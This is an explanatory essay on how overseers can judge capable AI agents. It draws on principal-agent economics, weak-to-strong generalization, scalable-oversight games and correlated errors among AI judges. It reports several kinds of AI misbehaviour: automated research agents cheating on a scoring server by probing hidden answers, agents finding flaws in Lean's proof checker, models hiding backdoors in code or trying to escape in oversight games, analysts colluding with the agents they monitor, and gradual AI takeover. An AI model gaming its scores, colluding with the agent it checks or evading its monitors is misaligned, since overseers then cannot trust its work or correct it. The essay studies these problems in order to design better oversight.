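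On this account, a critic biased somewhat toward finding fault could be more useful than a second system that shares the agent's bias toward getting work approved. The manager needs to know the direction of each one's bias.

The conclusion about shared biases depends on how the principal uses the advice. In *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, two experts each propose an action and the principal picks one of the proposals. In this model, a second expert can help even if it is as biased as the first or more so, and the principal prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposite ones. A principal who tends to accept the smaller of two inflated requests gives each expert a reason to ask for less. The principal needs very little expertise to do this, because it only has to see which request is smaller.

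### Asking each adviser what it has no stake in

Most real decisions involve more than one quantity. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that two biased advisers can be far more useful for such decisions than for decisions about one quantity.

Suppose the manager must choose how much to spend on speed and how much on security. The agent wants too much spent on speed but shares the manager's view of security, while the analyst wants too much spent on security but shares the manager's view of speed. The manager can ask the agent only about security and the analyst only about speed. Neither gains by distorting its answer, so the manager learns both figures exactly. The method also works when each adviser is biased about both quantities. If adviser *i*'s bias is a vector *b*ᵢ, with one entry for each quantity, the manager asks that adviser for the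 component of the truth at right angles to *b*ᵢ, where their interests match. The two answers determine the truth unless *b*₁ and *b*₂ lie along the same line.

That exception matters a good deal for AI, because two copies of one model, given the same role, would presumably have nearly parallel biases. The manager would be asking both copies the same question, one that neither has a reason to answer misleadingly, and would learn nothing about the direction in which they both mislead.

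Battaglini's proof also assumes that the two quantities can take any values, independently of each other. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) showed why this is a strong assumption. If the needs for speed and security can't together exceed the total budget, the agent can understate the need for security to leave room for a larger need for speed, so the supposedly neutral question about security is no longer neutral for it. Wolitzky adds that both papers study only the conditions under which the principal can learn everything, and that economists have done little work on the more realistic case in which two advisers reveal part of the truth.

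### Verifiable facts and paid advocates

Cheap talk is the worst case. Suppose instead that the agent holds ten test results that it can withhold but can't alter. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985; journal version 1986) analyses advisers of this kind.

One interested party may be enough if the principal assumes that any withheld evidence is unfavorable. For example, a manager who knows that there are ten results and that the agent wants approval can treat every missing result as a failure. The agent then gains nothing by hiding a failure and loses by hiding a pass. But the manager has to know what evidence exists and what the agent wants, and an overseer of a capable AI system may know neither.

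Competition can take the place of that knowledge. If an analyst that wants the work rejected holds the same ten results, it will disclose any failures the agent leaves out, and even a manager who naively believes the facts they are shown will decide correctly. The main condition is that, whenever the manager is about to make a wrong decision, at least one party prefers the right one and has the facts to bring it about, because if both benefit from the same mistake, neither will correct it.

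The key assumption is that nobody can forge the facts. Secure logs and independent tests come close to satisfying this assumption, but an agent's summary does not. The manager must also understand the facts presented.

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, studied advisers who first have to find the facts. They asked why courts rely on two partisan lawyers when one neutral investigator could look at both sides. Their answer depends on how the searchers are paid. For example, the manager may bring a release forward, push it back or leave the date alone. Searching for reasons to bring it forward costs *K* and succeeds with probability *x*, as does searching for reasons to push it back. The manager changes the date if reasons are found on exactly one side, and otherwise leaves it alone. The manager can't observe how hard anyone searched and can only pay a bonus *w* that depends on the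 decision.

A neutral investigator who has done one search gains from doing the other only if the first found nothing. If the first succeeded, a second success cancels it and the bonus disappears. The extra search therefore raises the chance of a bonus by *x*(1 − *x*) − *x*² = *x*(1 − 2*x*), so the investigator will do it only if

*w* ≥ K / [*x*(1 − 2*x*)].

An advocate for one side wins with probability *x*(1 − *x*) and needs only a bonus of *w* ≥ K / [*x*(1 − *x*)]. If *x* is 0.3, the neutral investigator expects to earn 3.5K for two searches that cost 2K, whereas two advocates expect to earn 2K in total for the same work. If *x* is one half or more, no bonus will persuade the neutral investigator to complete both searches.

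Advocates, however, hide evidence that hurts their side. The case for using them is also weaker for AI analysts than for lawyers, because a developer can record every file an analyst opens and reward thoroughness directly, which the manager in the model can't do. But a developer who rewards an analyst only for changing the overseer's mind has the same problem as the manager, since an analyst that finds good reasons on both sides gets no more reward than one that never looked.

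### Supervisors who side with the agent

All of this assumes that the second adviser does not collude with the first. Tirole (1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, studied a principal who employs a supervisor to watch an agent. The supervisor sometimes obtains evidence that the job is easier than the agent claims, and can hide this evidence but not invent it. The agent would lose some of its excess pay if the principal saw the evidence, so it has a reason to bribe the supervisor to keep quiet.

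The principal can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much for the evidence as the agent would pay to suppress it. If the agent stands to lose $10,000, the reward has to be about $10,000, minus whatever the agent and supervisor would waste in arranging a secret payment. The principal can also reduce what the agent stands to lose, for example by making its pay depend less on how hard the job is. Either way, supervision costs more than the supervisor's salary. An AI analyst that shares the aims of the AI system it supervises might protect that system without being paid.

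A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the arrangement between a supervisor and the party it supervises can matter. Industrial plants there had to commission environmental audits, and they chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a different audit system, leaving the rest as they were (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

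Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random instead of letting the plants choose them. A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee. Soon after the audits, independent technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

The old system was largely corrupt. In the plants that kept it, auditors reported that 7% exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied with the law. In response to the more accurate reports, the plants they audited cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

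Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully about plants that had not hired them, so incompetence can't explain the false readings. But the researchers changed several things together, so the experiment does not cleanly separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of central payment or repeat measurements.

A developer that selects and pays for the analyst for its own agent, and can replace that analyst, has much the same power over it as the Gujarat plants had over their auditors. A regulator could copy most of the remedy, but repeat measurements would be difficult. Technicians with the right equipment can measure a chimney's emissions again, whereas an overseer who can't establish whether a million lines of code are sound has no second measurement to compare with the analyst's.

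### Authority without information

Even an honest analyst may end up making the decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what happens. A principal who knows nothing about the options will usually approve an informed subordinate's proposal if their interests are reasonably close.

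The principal becomes informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability *e*. The principal really decides with probability E, and the subordinate with probability (1 − E)*e*. If E is 0.1 and *e* is 0.9, the subordinate effectively makes 81% of the decisions, although the principal signs all of them. The model fairly describes shifted dependence if an analyst takes the subordinate's place.

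Principals could investigate more, but in the model that has a drawback too, because it discourages the subordinate's initiative. The subordinate searches for good options because it hopes to get its way, and a principal who is often informed will often overrule it. The subordinate's reward for effort is therefore proportional to 1 − E, where E is the probability that the principal is informed. This matters for human employees, but it is less clear that an AI agent would search less because it expected to be overruled.

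Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, apply similar reasoning to chief executives and company boards. They ask what happens to information when both sides get AI, which is very close to the overseer's question, although the agent in their model is a person with an AI adviser, not an AI system.

A board has two jobs that pull against each other. It advises the chief executive on problems she can't solve, and it can replace her with someone better. Asking for advice reveals that she is stuck, which may cost her the job. Shareholders want her to ask, so they deliberately appoint a board that will not always dismiss her. A stuck chief executive who asks gets her bonus *w* only if the board solves the problem, which it does with probability 1 − η, and keeps her job only if the board turns out to be lenient. If the board is tough with probability π and the job is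 worth B to her, she asks when

(1 − η)*w* + (1 − π)B ≥ B.

If she has a private AI adviser that solves a fraction κ of the problems she can't, the right-hand side rises to κ*w* + B. It rises because she can keep quiet, try the AI's answer and perhaps still collect the bonus. Shareholders then have to make the board friendlier so that she keeps consulting it. In equilibrium she does, so the harm comes from the AI's availability rather than her use of it.

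With the values Ferreira and Li use for their graphs, the board solves 60% of the problems that reach it, and the best probability of a tough board without AI is 50%. If an AI solves 20% of the problems that the chief executive can't, that probability falls to about 28%. If the AI also makes her 50% better at solving problems herself, her bonus can be smaller. She then has less to gain from the board's help, and the probability falls to about 23%. Because a tough board is less likely, weak chief executives stay longer.

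The board can adopt AI as well. Suppose the board now solves 80% of the problems, a gain of 20 percentage points, which equals the share the chief executive's AI can solve alone. The probability of a tough board recovers only to about 34%. In the model, AI strengthens monitoring overall only if it improves the directors' advice by considerably more than it improves the chief executive's alternatives. Her AI hurts the board in two ways, by giving her an alternative to the board's help and by lowering the bonus that made that help attractive. Better advice from the board offsets only the first effect.

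One result bears directly on analysts. Ferreira and Li found that letting the board use AI to discover for itself that the chief executive is stuck doesn't change her incentives. Her contract already makes asking at least as good for her as staying silent, so the chance of being found out doesn't affect her choice. They note that the result would change if the board could prove she had withheld something and write penalties for it into her contract, but they assume strategic problems are too complicated for that.

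That assumption fits AI agents much less well. A secure log can show that an agent saw a failed test and left it out of its report, and a developer can penalise the omission in training. The model is convincing for information that people share voluntarily, but it is a poor reason to skip inspection when inspection can produce proof.

### Whether the theory fits an overseer who knows less

Researchers disagree about how much of this carries over to AI. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) that it carries over well. They consider systems in which one AI model gives tasks to others and combines their results. The subordinate models have private information because each sees different text, their internal numbers are hard to interpret, and they may not reveal their reasoning. If their goals also differ from the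 supervisor's, Rauba and colleagues see a principal-agent problem, for which economists have standard remedies. Monitoring and rewards for results address hidden actions, and careful testing before delegation addresses hidden characteristics.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) argues that agency theory is good at identifying problems such as unequal information and uncertain loyalty. But its solutions, which are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, might fail with systems that make decisions people cannot interpret, at a speed and scale they cannot follow. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user has not specified which methods are acceptable and may not be able to think of most of them.

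The theory is hardest to apply when the overseer can't anticipate what the agent might do. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the principal knows the size of the adviser's bias and every value the truth could take. In most models of delegation, the principal knows every action open to the agent, but not which one it took. A manager who has never considered that an agent might rewrite the tests lacks that knowledge. Models in which the principal is less capable than the agent are rare.

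The economist Robin Hanson nevertheless found the literature reassuring in 2019. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems gradually gain influence at people's expense. Hanson objected that this would require losses from delegation to become enormous as agents grew more intelligent, and that economists had found no such pattern. Christiano replied that the scenario needs only ordinary losses, because the outcome depends on how AI systems later use the wealth and influence they have accumulated. The economic models don't cover that later stage. The absence of catastrophe from these models is weak evidence against one, since most of them leave out the unknown actions that would cause it.

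Economists could add actions that the principal doesn't know about to the models, but some doubt that this would teach anyone much. If a modeller assumes that the principal has overlooked a disastrous action that the agent would like to take, the disaster follows immediately, and nobody can learn from the model whether a real overseer has overlooked one. A simple model can still be useful when its conclusion follows quickly, and defenders of the approach point out that patients and investors are also unaware of much that their doctors and fund managers could do, yet economists understand those relationships tolerably well.

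The enforcement objection, that a court may have little power over an AI system, seems weaker. Economic models usually assume that a court will uphold the contract, but a developer can use rewards in training to do part of what a contract does, without needing a court. These rewards work only as well as the developer can judge the agent's work, which is the original problem of oversight.

The overseer therefore needs to know more to apply some of these results than others. Calculating how far to discount an agent's claims requires knowing its bias, which nobody can currently measure precisely. Hiring an analyst with the opposite bias requires knowing only the direction of the agent's bias. The Gujarat regulator needed even less theory, since it only had to keep the plants from choosing their auditors and send someone to repeat a random sample of the measurements.

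## Whether a weaker analyst can judge a stronger agent

The technicians in Gujarat knew how to measure a chimney's emissions, but an AI analyst may not understand what the agent has done, even with all the logs and files it needs and no reason to slant its report. Choosing a more capable analyst only partly solves this. If the analyst is as able as the agent, an overseer who couldn't judge the agent's work will have as much trouble judging the analyst's. A weaker analyst is easier to trust, since people have had longer to test it and it is probably worse at deceiving them, but it may miss something important in the agent's work.

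Supporters of using weaker analysts mostly rely on the idea that checking work is easier than doing it, which is more true of some kinds of work than others.

### A proof and a research plan

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Nobody could have read it in a day, but Lean's users certified it as correct the next day.

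The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the proof was checked. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the new code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved the vetted statement rather than an easier one that looked similar. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, working from an exported copy so that malicious code in the original could not interfere. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) recorded that one of these checkers finished checking the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

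None of these programs could have found the proof, and they are far weaker than the system whose work they checked. They could still check it because a Lean proof is valid if every step obeys fixed rules, and a checker only has to apply those rules.

Even so, proof checkers can have flaws. AI agents have found some in Lean's own checker, as Lean's creator, de Moura, explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Lean now comes with four more checkers, including one that Claude wrote under heavy supervision, together with a proof that it is consistent. A false proof would have to get past all of them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-written Lean code should be trusted only after tests like those above, which in many cases nobody has yet run systematically. People also still have to check that the statement being proved means what they think it means.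 The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short, and experts can study it at leisure. The manager of the Rust rewrite has no such statement to check, because nobody has written down exactly what it would mean for a million lines of software to work.

Other tasks are as hard to check as to do, or harder. According to the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Anyone can recommend a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for people.

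A research plan, like a diet and unlike a proof, can't be fully judged by checking each step. Suppose an agent proposes a five-year programme to make AI systems honest, in which every experiment measures honesty with the same set of questions. An analyst could confirm that every experiment was run competently and every calculation was correct. But if the questions actually measure whether a model recognises a test, the mistake may go unnoticed until a model trained under the programme lies about something important.

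*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) calls work like this a *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task*, one that has no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Its historical example is the aether. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, despite a lack of evidence, that this substance carried light waves, and they abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Their mistake could go uncorrected for decades without serious harm, but a developer who wrongly concludes that an AI system is safe may release it before anyone discovers the error.

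Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to be harder to spot in AI research than in human research. Training an agent to win reviewers' approval removes only the errors they notice. The agent's mistakes may also differ from the human mistakes that reviewers have learned to recognise. An analyst that learned to judge research from the same reviewers would probably miss many of the same errors.

Overseers can sometimes make work easier to check. They can prepare an answer key or a thorough set of tests in advance, and they can refuse work in a form they can't follow. For example, no general method can tell whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop running, but it is easy to write a program that obviously will, and an overseer can reject any program for which this isn't obvious. Asking for a proof in Lean, which software can check, applies the same policy. Overseers will reject some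 good work this way, and the policy doesn't help with research plans, since nobody knows how to write one that is obviously sound.

What the analyst reports also matters. If it claims that a program has a security hole, someone can test the claim by attacking the program, but the overseer has no comparable test for a claim that the program has no holes.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

A weak supervisor might not need to judge every answer correctly if a strong model can learn the right task from labels that are partly wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with a small model standing in for people and a large one for a future system that outperforms them. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels, many of which were wrong. To see how well the large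 model could have done at best, they trained another copy of it on correct labels.

Their measure, *performance gap recovered* or PGR, is the share of the distance between the supervisor and this ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the student gets 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor would have a PGR of 0.

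GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident in its own predictions, even where those predictions contradicted the labels. But students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two ChatGPT replies a person would prefer, the task that most resembles judging an agent's work.

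The students could outdo their teachers because they had already learned a great deal from their original training text, and the labels only had to get them to use it. But a student may instead learn to reproduce its supervisor's mistakes, much as the reporter in the diamond thought experiment learns to simulate a person watching the video. On the ChatGPT task, students with far weaker supervisors improved at first, then got worse as they began to fit the supervisors' errors. Larger students copied fewer of these errors, which is encouraging. But people's errors may be easier for future models to copy than a small model's were for GPT-4, because future models will have learned so much about how people think. The students' training text also contained human-level work on similar tasks, which may have given them an unfair advantage.

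Later theory identifies the weak supervisor as the main limit. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows that the strong model's errors depend heavily on how well the weak model performs on new examples and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Similarity between the two models may also matter.

### Automated alignment researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI agents had become much better than its researchers at raising the PGR. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a weak model with about half a billion parameters and a strong one with about four billion. The task was again to predict which chat replies people prefer. Each copy worked in its own sandbox and shared its findings with the others on a forum. A separate server held the correct answers and returned a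 PGR score for each attempt.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 combined working hours and about $18,000. The researchers found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive, but called some alien. One alien idea, which scored 0.75, was to keep only the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fitted the strong model's internal grouping of the data.

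The best method also worked on tasks the agents had not used to develop it, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. The researchers then used the company's production systems to test a method on Claude Sonnet 4. It had scored 0.78 earlier, but here it improved results by only half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect that they adapted it poorly, but they also say that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

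The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the weak model. Others worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Because they had allowed unlimited scoring, the 0.97 is the best of many attempts on the same test data. The 0.94 on mathematics is more convincing evidence that the method works.

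A follow-up comes closer to the overseer's situation because it has a weaker model improve a stronger one. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked Claude Sonnet 5 to write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution raised the Opus version's score on an automated audit of ten kinds of misbehaviour to 65%, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released. This is impressive for around 2,400 training examples, but the two models were nearly equal in general capability, scoring 156 and 158 on one index. The work also covered only failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, a restriction reflected in the title of another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate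 Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

### Why a good student does not make its teacher an auditor

These experiments show that a strong model trained on weak labels can do well, but not that the weak model can tell whether a particular piece of the strong model's work is good. Burns and colleagues draw this distinction when they say that most work on scalable oversight tries to improve people's supervision, whereas theirs tries to get good results despite poor supervision.

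Suppose the earlier supervisor, which is right 60% of the time, and its student, which is right 75% of the time, answer 100 yes-or-no questions. For simplicity, assume the student is right whenever the supervisor is. The student is then also right on 15 of the 40 questions that the supervisor gets wrong. The supervisor then audits the student's answers, approving those it agrees with and rejecting the rest.

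| The student's answers | Supervisor approves | Supervisor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 75 correct | 60 | 15 |
| 25 wrong | 25 | 0 |

The supervisor approves every wrong answer and rejects only correct ones, yet the PGR is still a respectable 0.5. A real supervisor would do better if it could answer some of the questions the student got wrong, or if it could follow the student's reasoning, but the PGR doesn't measure whether it can do either.

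An overseer could instead use the student as the analyst. Anthropic similarly suggests using better weak-to-strong methods to train AI researchers to evaluate work that is hard to verify. The overseer would then have a strong analyst but would need some other reason to trust it. Calculating a PGR requires correct answers, which the overseer doesn't have for this work. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing such methods on problems that experts can judge and other people can't, so that the experts can supply the answers. This would be useful evidence, but it wouldn't show whether a method that works on those problems also works on problems that even experts can't judge.

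### Four games between unequal models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight changes with the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to maintain oversight and the other tries to defeat it.

They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is E_O and its adversary's is E_A, then

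P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_A − E_O)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its adversary has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower has a chance of about 9%. Every model received two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as adversary. The researchers compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies, and fitted lines to predict how well a model would play each role from its general rating. The table gives their estimates for an overseer whose general rating is 400 points below its adversary's.

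| Game | What the adversary does | What the overseer does | Overseer's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides in a group and eliminates the other players | Tries to identify it through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argues for whichever side it has | Picks the correct answer from the transcript | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a harmful change in a program | Tries to flag the altered program | 10.0% |
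| Wargames | Tries to escape from a fictional AI company | Tries to stop it | 9.4% |

On these estimates, an overseer this much weaker than the agent usually fails. Debate has the highest success rate only because a judge who guesses at random wins half the time, whereas random play almost never succeeds in the other games.

How well a weaker overseer does depends on the task as well as the difference in ability. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, general ability helped the overseer more than it helped the adversary. In Backdoor Code it helped the adversary more, because stronger models were more likely to produce a change that worked, though they were no better at hiding it.

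Engels and colleagues also calculated whether a chain of overseers would do better than a single one. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Each step is easier than a single large one, but all of them must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

In a hypothetical game, an overseer has a 600-point advantage over an equally capable adversary, and the final adversary is 800 points more capable than the first overseer. In a single step, the overseer is 200 points behind and succeeds 24% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each overseer is 400 points ahead and succeeds 91% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds about 68% of the time. Eight steps give about 65%, because there are more chances to fail. If the game gives overseers no advantage, a single step succeeds 1% of the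 time and four steps only 0.3%. Chains therefore help when the task already favours the overseer and hurt when it doesn't. The percentages in the table assume the best number of steps.

These figures are rough guides. The researchers told the models to misbehave, and many of the hidden changes would have been obvious to a person. The players were models from 2025 or earlier. Nobody ran the chains of overseers, and the calculation treats their steps as independent, although a fooled overseer could pass its mistake on to all the others.

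### Analysts that help to check analysts

A person could stay in charge at every step and use AI help to check each analyst, instead of handing the whole job to the next model. Two proposals from 2018 work this way. In *iterated amplification* (Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei), a person divides a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train a new model to give the combined answer directly. The new model answers the smaller questions in the next round, so the person can take on harder questions. In *recursive reward modelling* (Jan Leike and colleagues), the user trains assistants to help evaluate an agent, and can train further assistants to help evaluate those.

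The manager of the Rust rewrite might have one analyst compare how the old and new programs behave and another look for memory faults. A third could break the comparison into pairs of outputs, which the manager could check for a match without knowing any Rust. This works if the manager can answer every question that remains after the work is broken down, and if those answers together are enough to judge the whole rewrite.

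Small errors may also add up. If a verdict needs 100 judgements to be correct, and each is independently correct 99% of the time, all of them will be correct only 37% of the time. Checking each judgement twice would help, provided the two checks don't make the same mistakes. In iterated amplification, the new model also learns from the combined answers, so an unnoticed error becomes part of the help available in the next round.

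Bowkis and colleagues doubt that these schemes can handle judgements about whether an AI system is safe. Some of the smaller questions will still require judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed test model reveals about a real one. Dividing up the work is still worthwhile if these questions are easier than the original, but it is not known whether they are.

Their other objection is about combining the answers. Suppose an agent produces ten papers, and each reports a result that is twice as likely if the next system is safe as if it isn't. An overseer who starts at even odds and treats the papers as independent will be 99.9% confident that the system is safe. If all ten depend on the same assumption and amount to one piece of evidence, the overseer should be only 67% confident. The overseer could therefore be badly overconfident even if every paper is correct. The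 overseer could ask an agent to select the few papers that matter most, but would then depend on the agent's selection.

### Specialised analysts

The dilemma holds only if an analyst good enough to judge the agent must be about as capable as the agent in general. Transluce disputes that premise, since its case for specialised oversight assistants depends on skill at oversight being separable from general ability.

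To build such an assistant, developers need many oversight tasks whose results a computer can score. Transluce has tried this on the task of explaining what makes a unit in a neural network active. An analyst writes a description, such as "mentions of dates". Another model uses the description to predict when the unit will be active, and the score depends on how well the predictions match the recorded activity. Transluce trained an eight-billion-parameter model on the best-scoring descriptions, and it outperformed GPT-4, a much larger general-purpose model. Transluce has also trained analysts to search for prompts that make a model misbehave, with another AI model judging whether each reply counts as misbehaviour.

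The explanation result is good evidence that a smaller model can beat a larger one at part of an overseer's job, but that part is narrow, and the recorded activity provides the correct answers. An analyst can also raise its score by writing descriptions that suit the model making the predictions. Transluce's researchers think this probably happens to some extent, although the higher-scoring descriptions also looked better when they checked samples by hand. The search for bad behaviour has no correct answers to check against, so it is only as reliable as the AI judge.

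The essay that gave the example of the diet also proposes a "verifier's law", that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If that is right, specialised analysts will improve fastest at finding faults that someone can demonstrate, such as a prompt that makes a model misbehave. They will improve more slowly at recognising a subtle cheat that fools expert programmers or a research plan that measures the wrong thing, because developers can't reliably score those answers. Supporters reply that complicated properties are made of simpler ones, and that an analyst could learn to verify the parts and how they fit together. This may work for a computer program, whose parts interact according to fixed rules, but with a research plan, the overseer mostly needs help deciding how the parts fit together.

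## How independent the analyst is

Suppose the manager of the Rust rewrite finds an analyst that can review a million lines of code, and it agrees with the agent that the software works. Their agreement is good evidence only if the analyst would have reported something different had the software been faulty. It might not have if it relied on the agent's summary, tends to make the same mistakes as the agent, or gains when the overseer approves the work. An analyst can therefore be independent in one of these ways but not in the others.

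| Kind of independence | What it requires | An analyst that has it and lacks the others |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The analyst examines things the agent did not write or select | A second copy of the agent that runs the old test suite on a secure machine |
| Errors | Given the same evidence, the analyst goes wrong on different cases | A small, differently built model from the agent's developer that sees only files the agent picked out, and earns a reward whenever the work passes |
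| Interests | The analyst gains nothing from approval | A copy of the agent that its developer has retrained to look for faults, but that reads only the agent's summary |
| Supplier | Another organisation makes and runs the analyst | A rival company's model that learned from much the same text, reads only the agent's summary, and works for a firm that loses the contract if it rejects the work |

Overseers can often arrange independent evidence by giving the analyst secure logs and fresh tests. The other kinds of independence depend largely on who made the analyst and how, which an overseer usually can't change and may not know.

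### When two systems make the same mistakes

Suppose the agent and the analyst each judge whether 100 components work, and each is wrong about 20 of them. If *p* is the share that each gets wrong and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong about the same component is

P(both wrong) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If their errors are independent (ρ = 0), they are both wrong on 4 components. If their errors correlate at 0.6, they are both wrong on a share of 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.136, or 13.6 components.

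| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 73.6 |
| Only the agent wrong | 16 | 6.4 |
| Only the analyst wrong | 16 | 6.4 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 13.6 |

The manager sees only whether the agent and the analyst agree. With independent errors, they agree on 68 components and are wrong about 6% of those, compared with 20% for the agent alone. With correlated errors, they agree on about 87 components and are wrong about 16% of those, so the analyst's agreement adds very little. The manager might trust the correlated pair more because they disagree less often.

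### How alike the models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different developers. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

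These shared errors affect *AI judges*, which are models that grade other models' answers and are about the simplest kind of analyst. A judge that relies on its own knowledge will accept a wrong answer it would have given itself and reject a right answer it doesn't know. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, and underrated more accurate ones. A weak analyst may therefore underrate a strong agent and still miss the errors they share.

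Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them by chance, so raw agreement makes good models look alike. The measure asks how much of the remaining room for agreement the models fill:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

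If the two models actually agree on 91% of the questions, κ is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than their accuracy implies. On questions with more than two options, two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. The measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options don't count as disagreeing completely.

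Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Barring a model from marking its own work is therefore not enough to make the marking neutral.

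Differences between models can also be useful in training. Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiments with 12 pairs of small models and found that students gained more from supervisors whose mistakes differed from their own. The weak supervisors got some questions right that the strong models got wrong even after training on correct labels. Students trained by the weak supervisors answered 42% of these correctly, so they must have learned something from them that the strong models lacked. A weaker analyst may likewise know something that the agent doesn't.

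This kind of difference may be getting rarer. When Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Those were older models answering multiple-choice questions, but newer evidence points the same way. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Across six leading models, those from different providers shared errors about as much (0.42) as three Gemini models did with one another (0.40).

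Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which would make every accurate judge look wrong at once. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the labels at random, and this hardly affected the correlation among ten weaker judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the cases, and a few bad labels could affect the correlation a great deal among judges that are wrong on only 8%.

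Adding more analysts does little to solve the problem. If *n* analysts have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their verdicts carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

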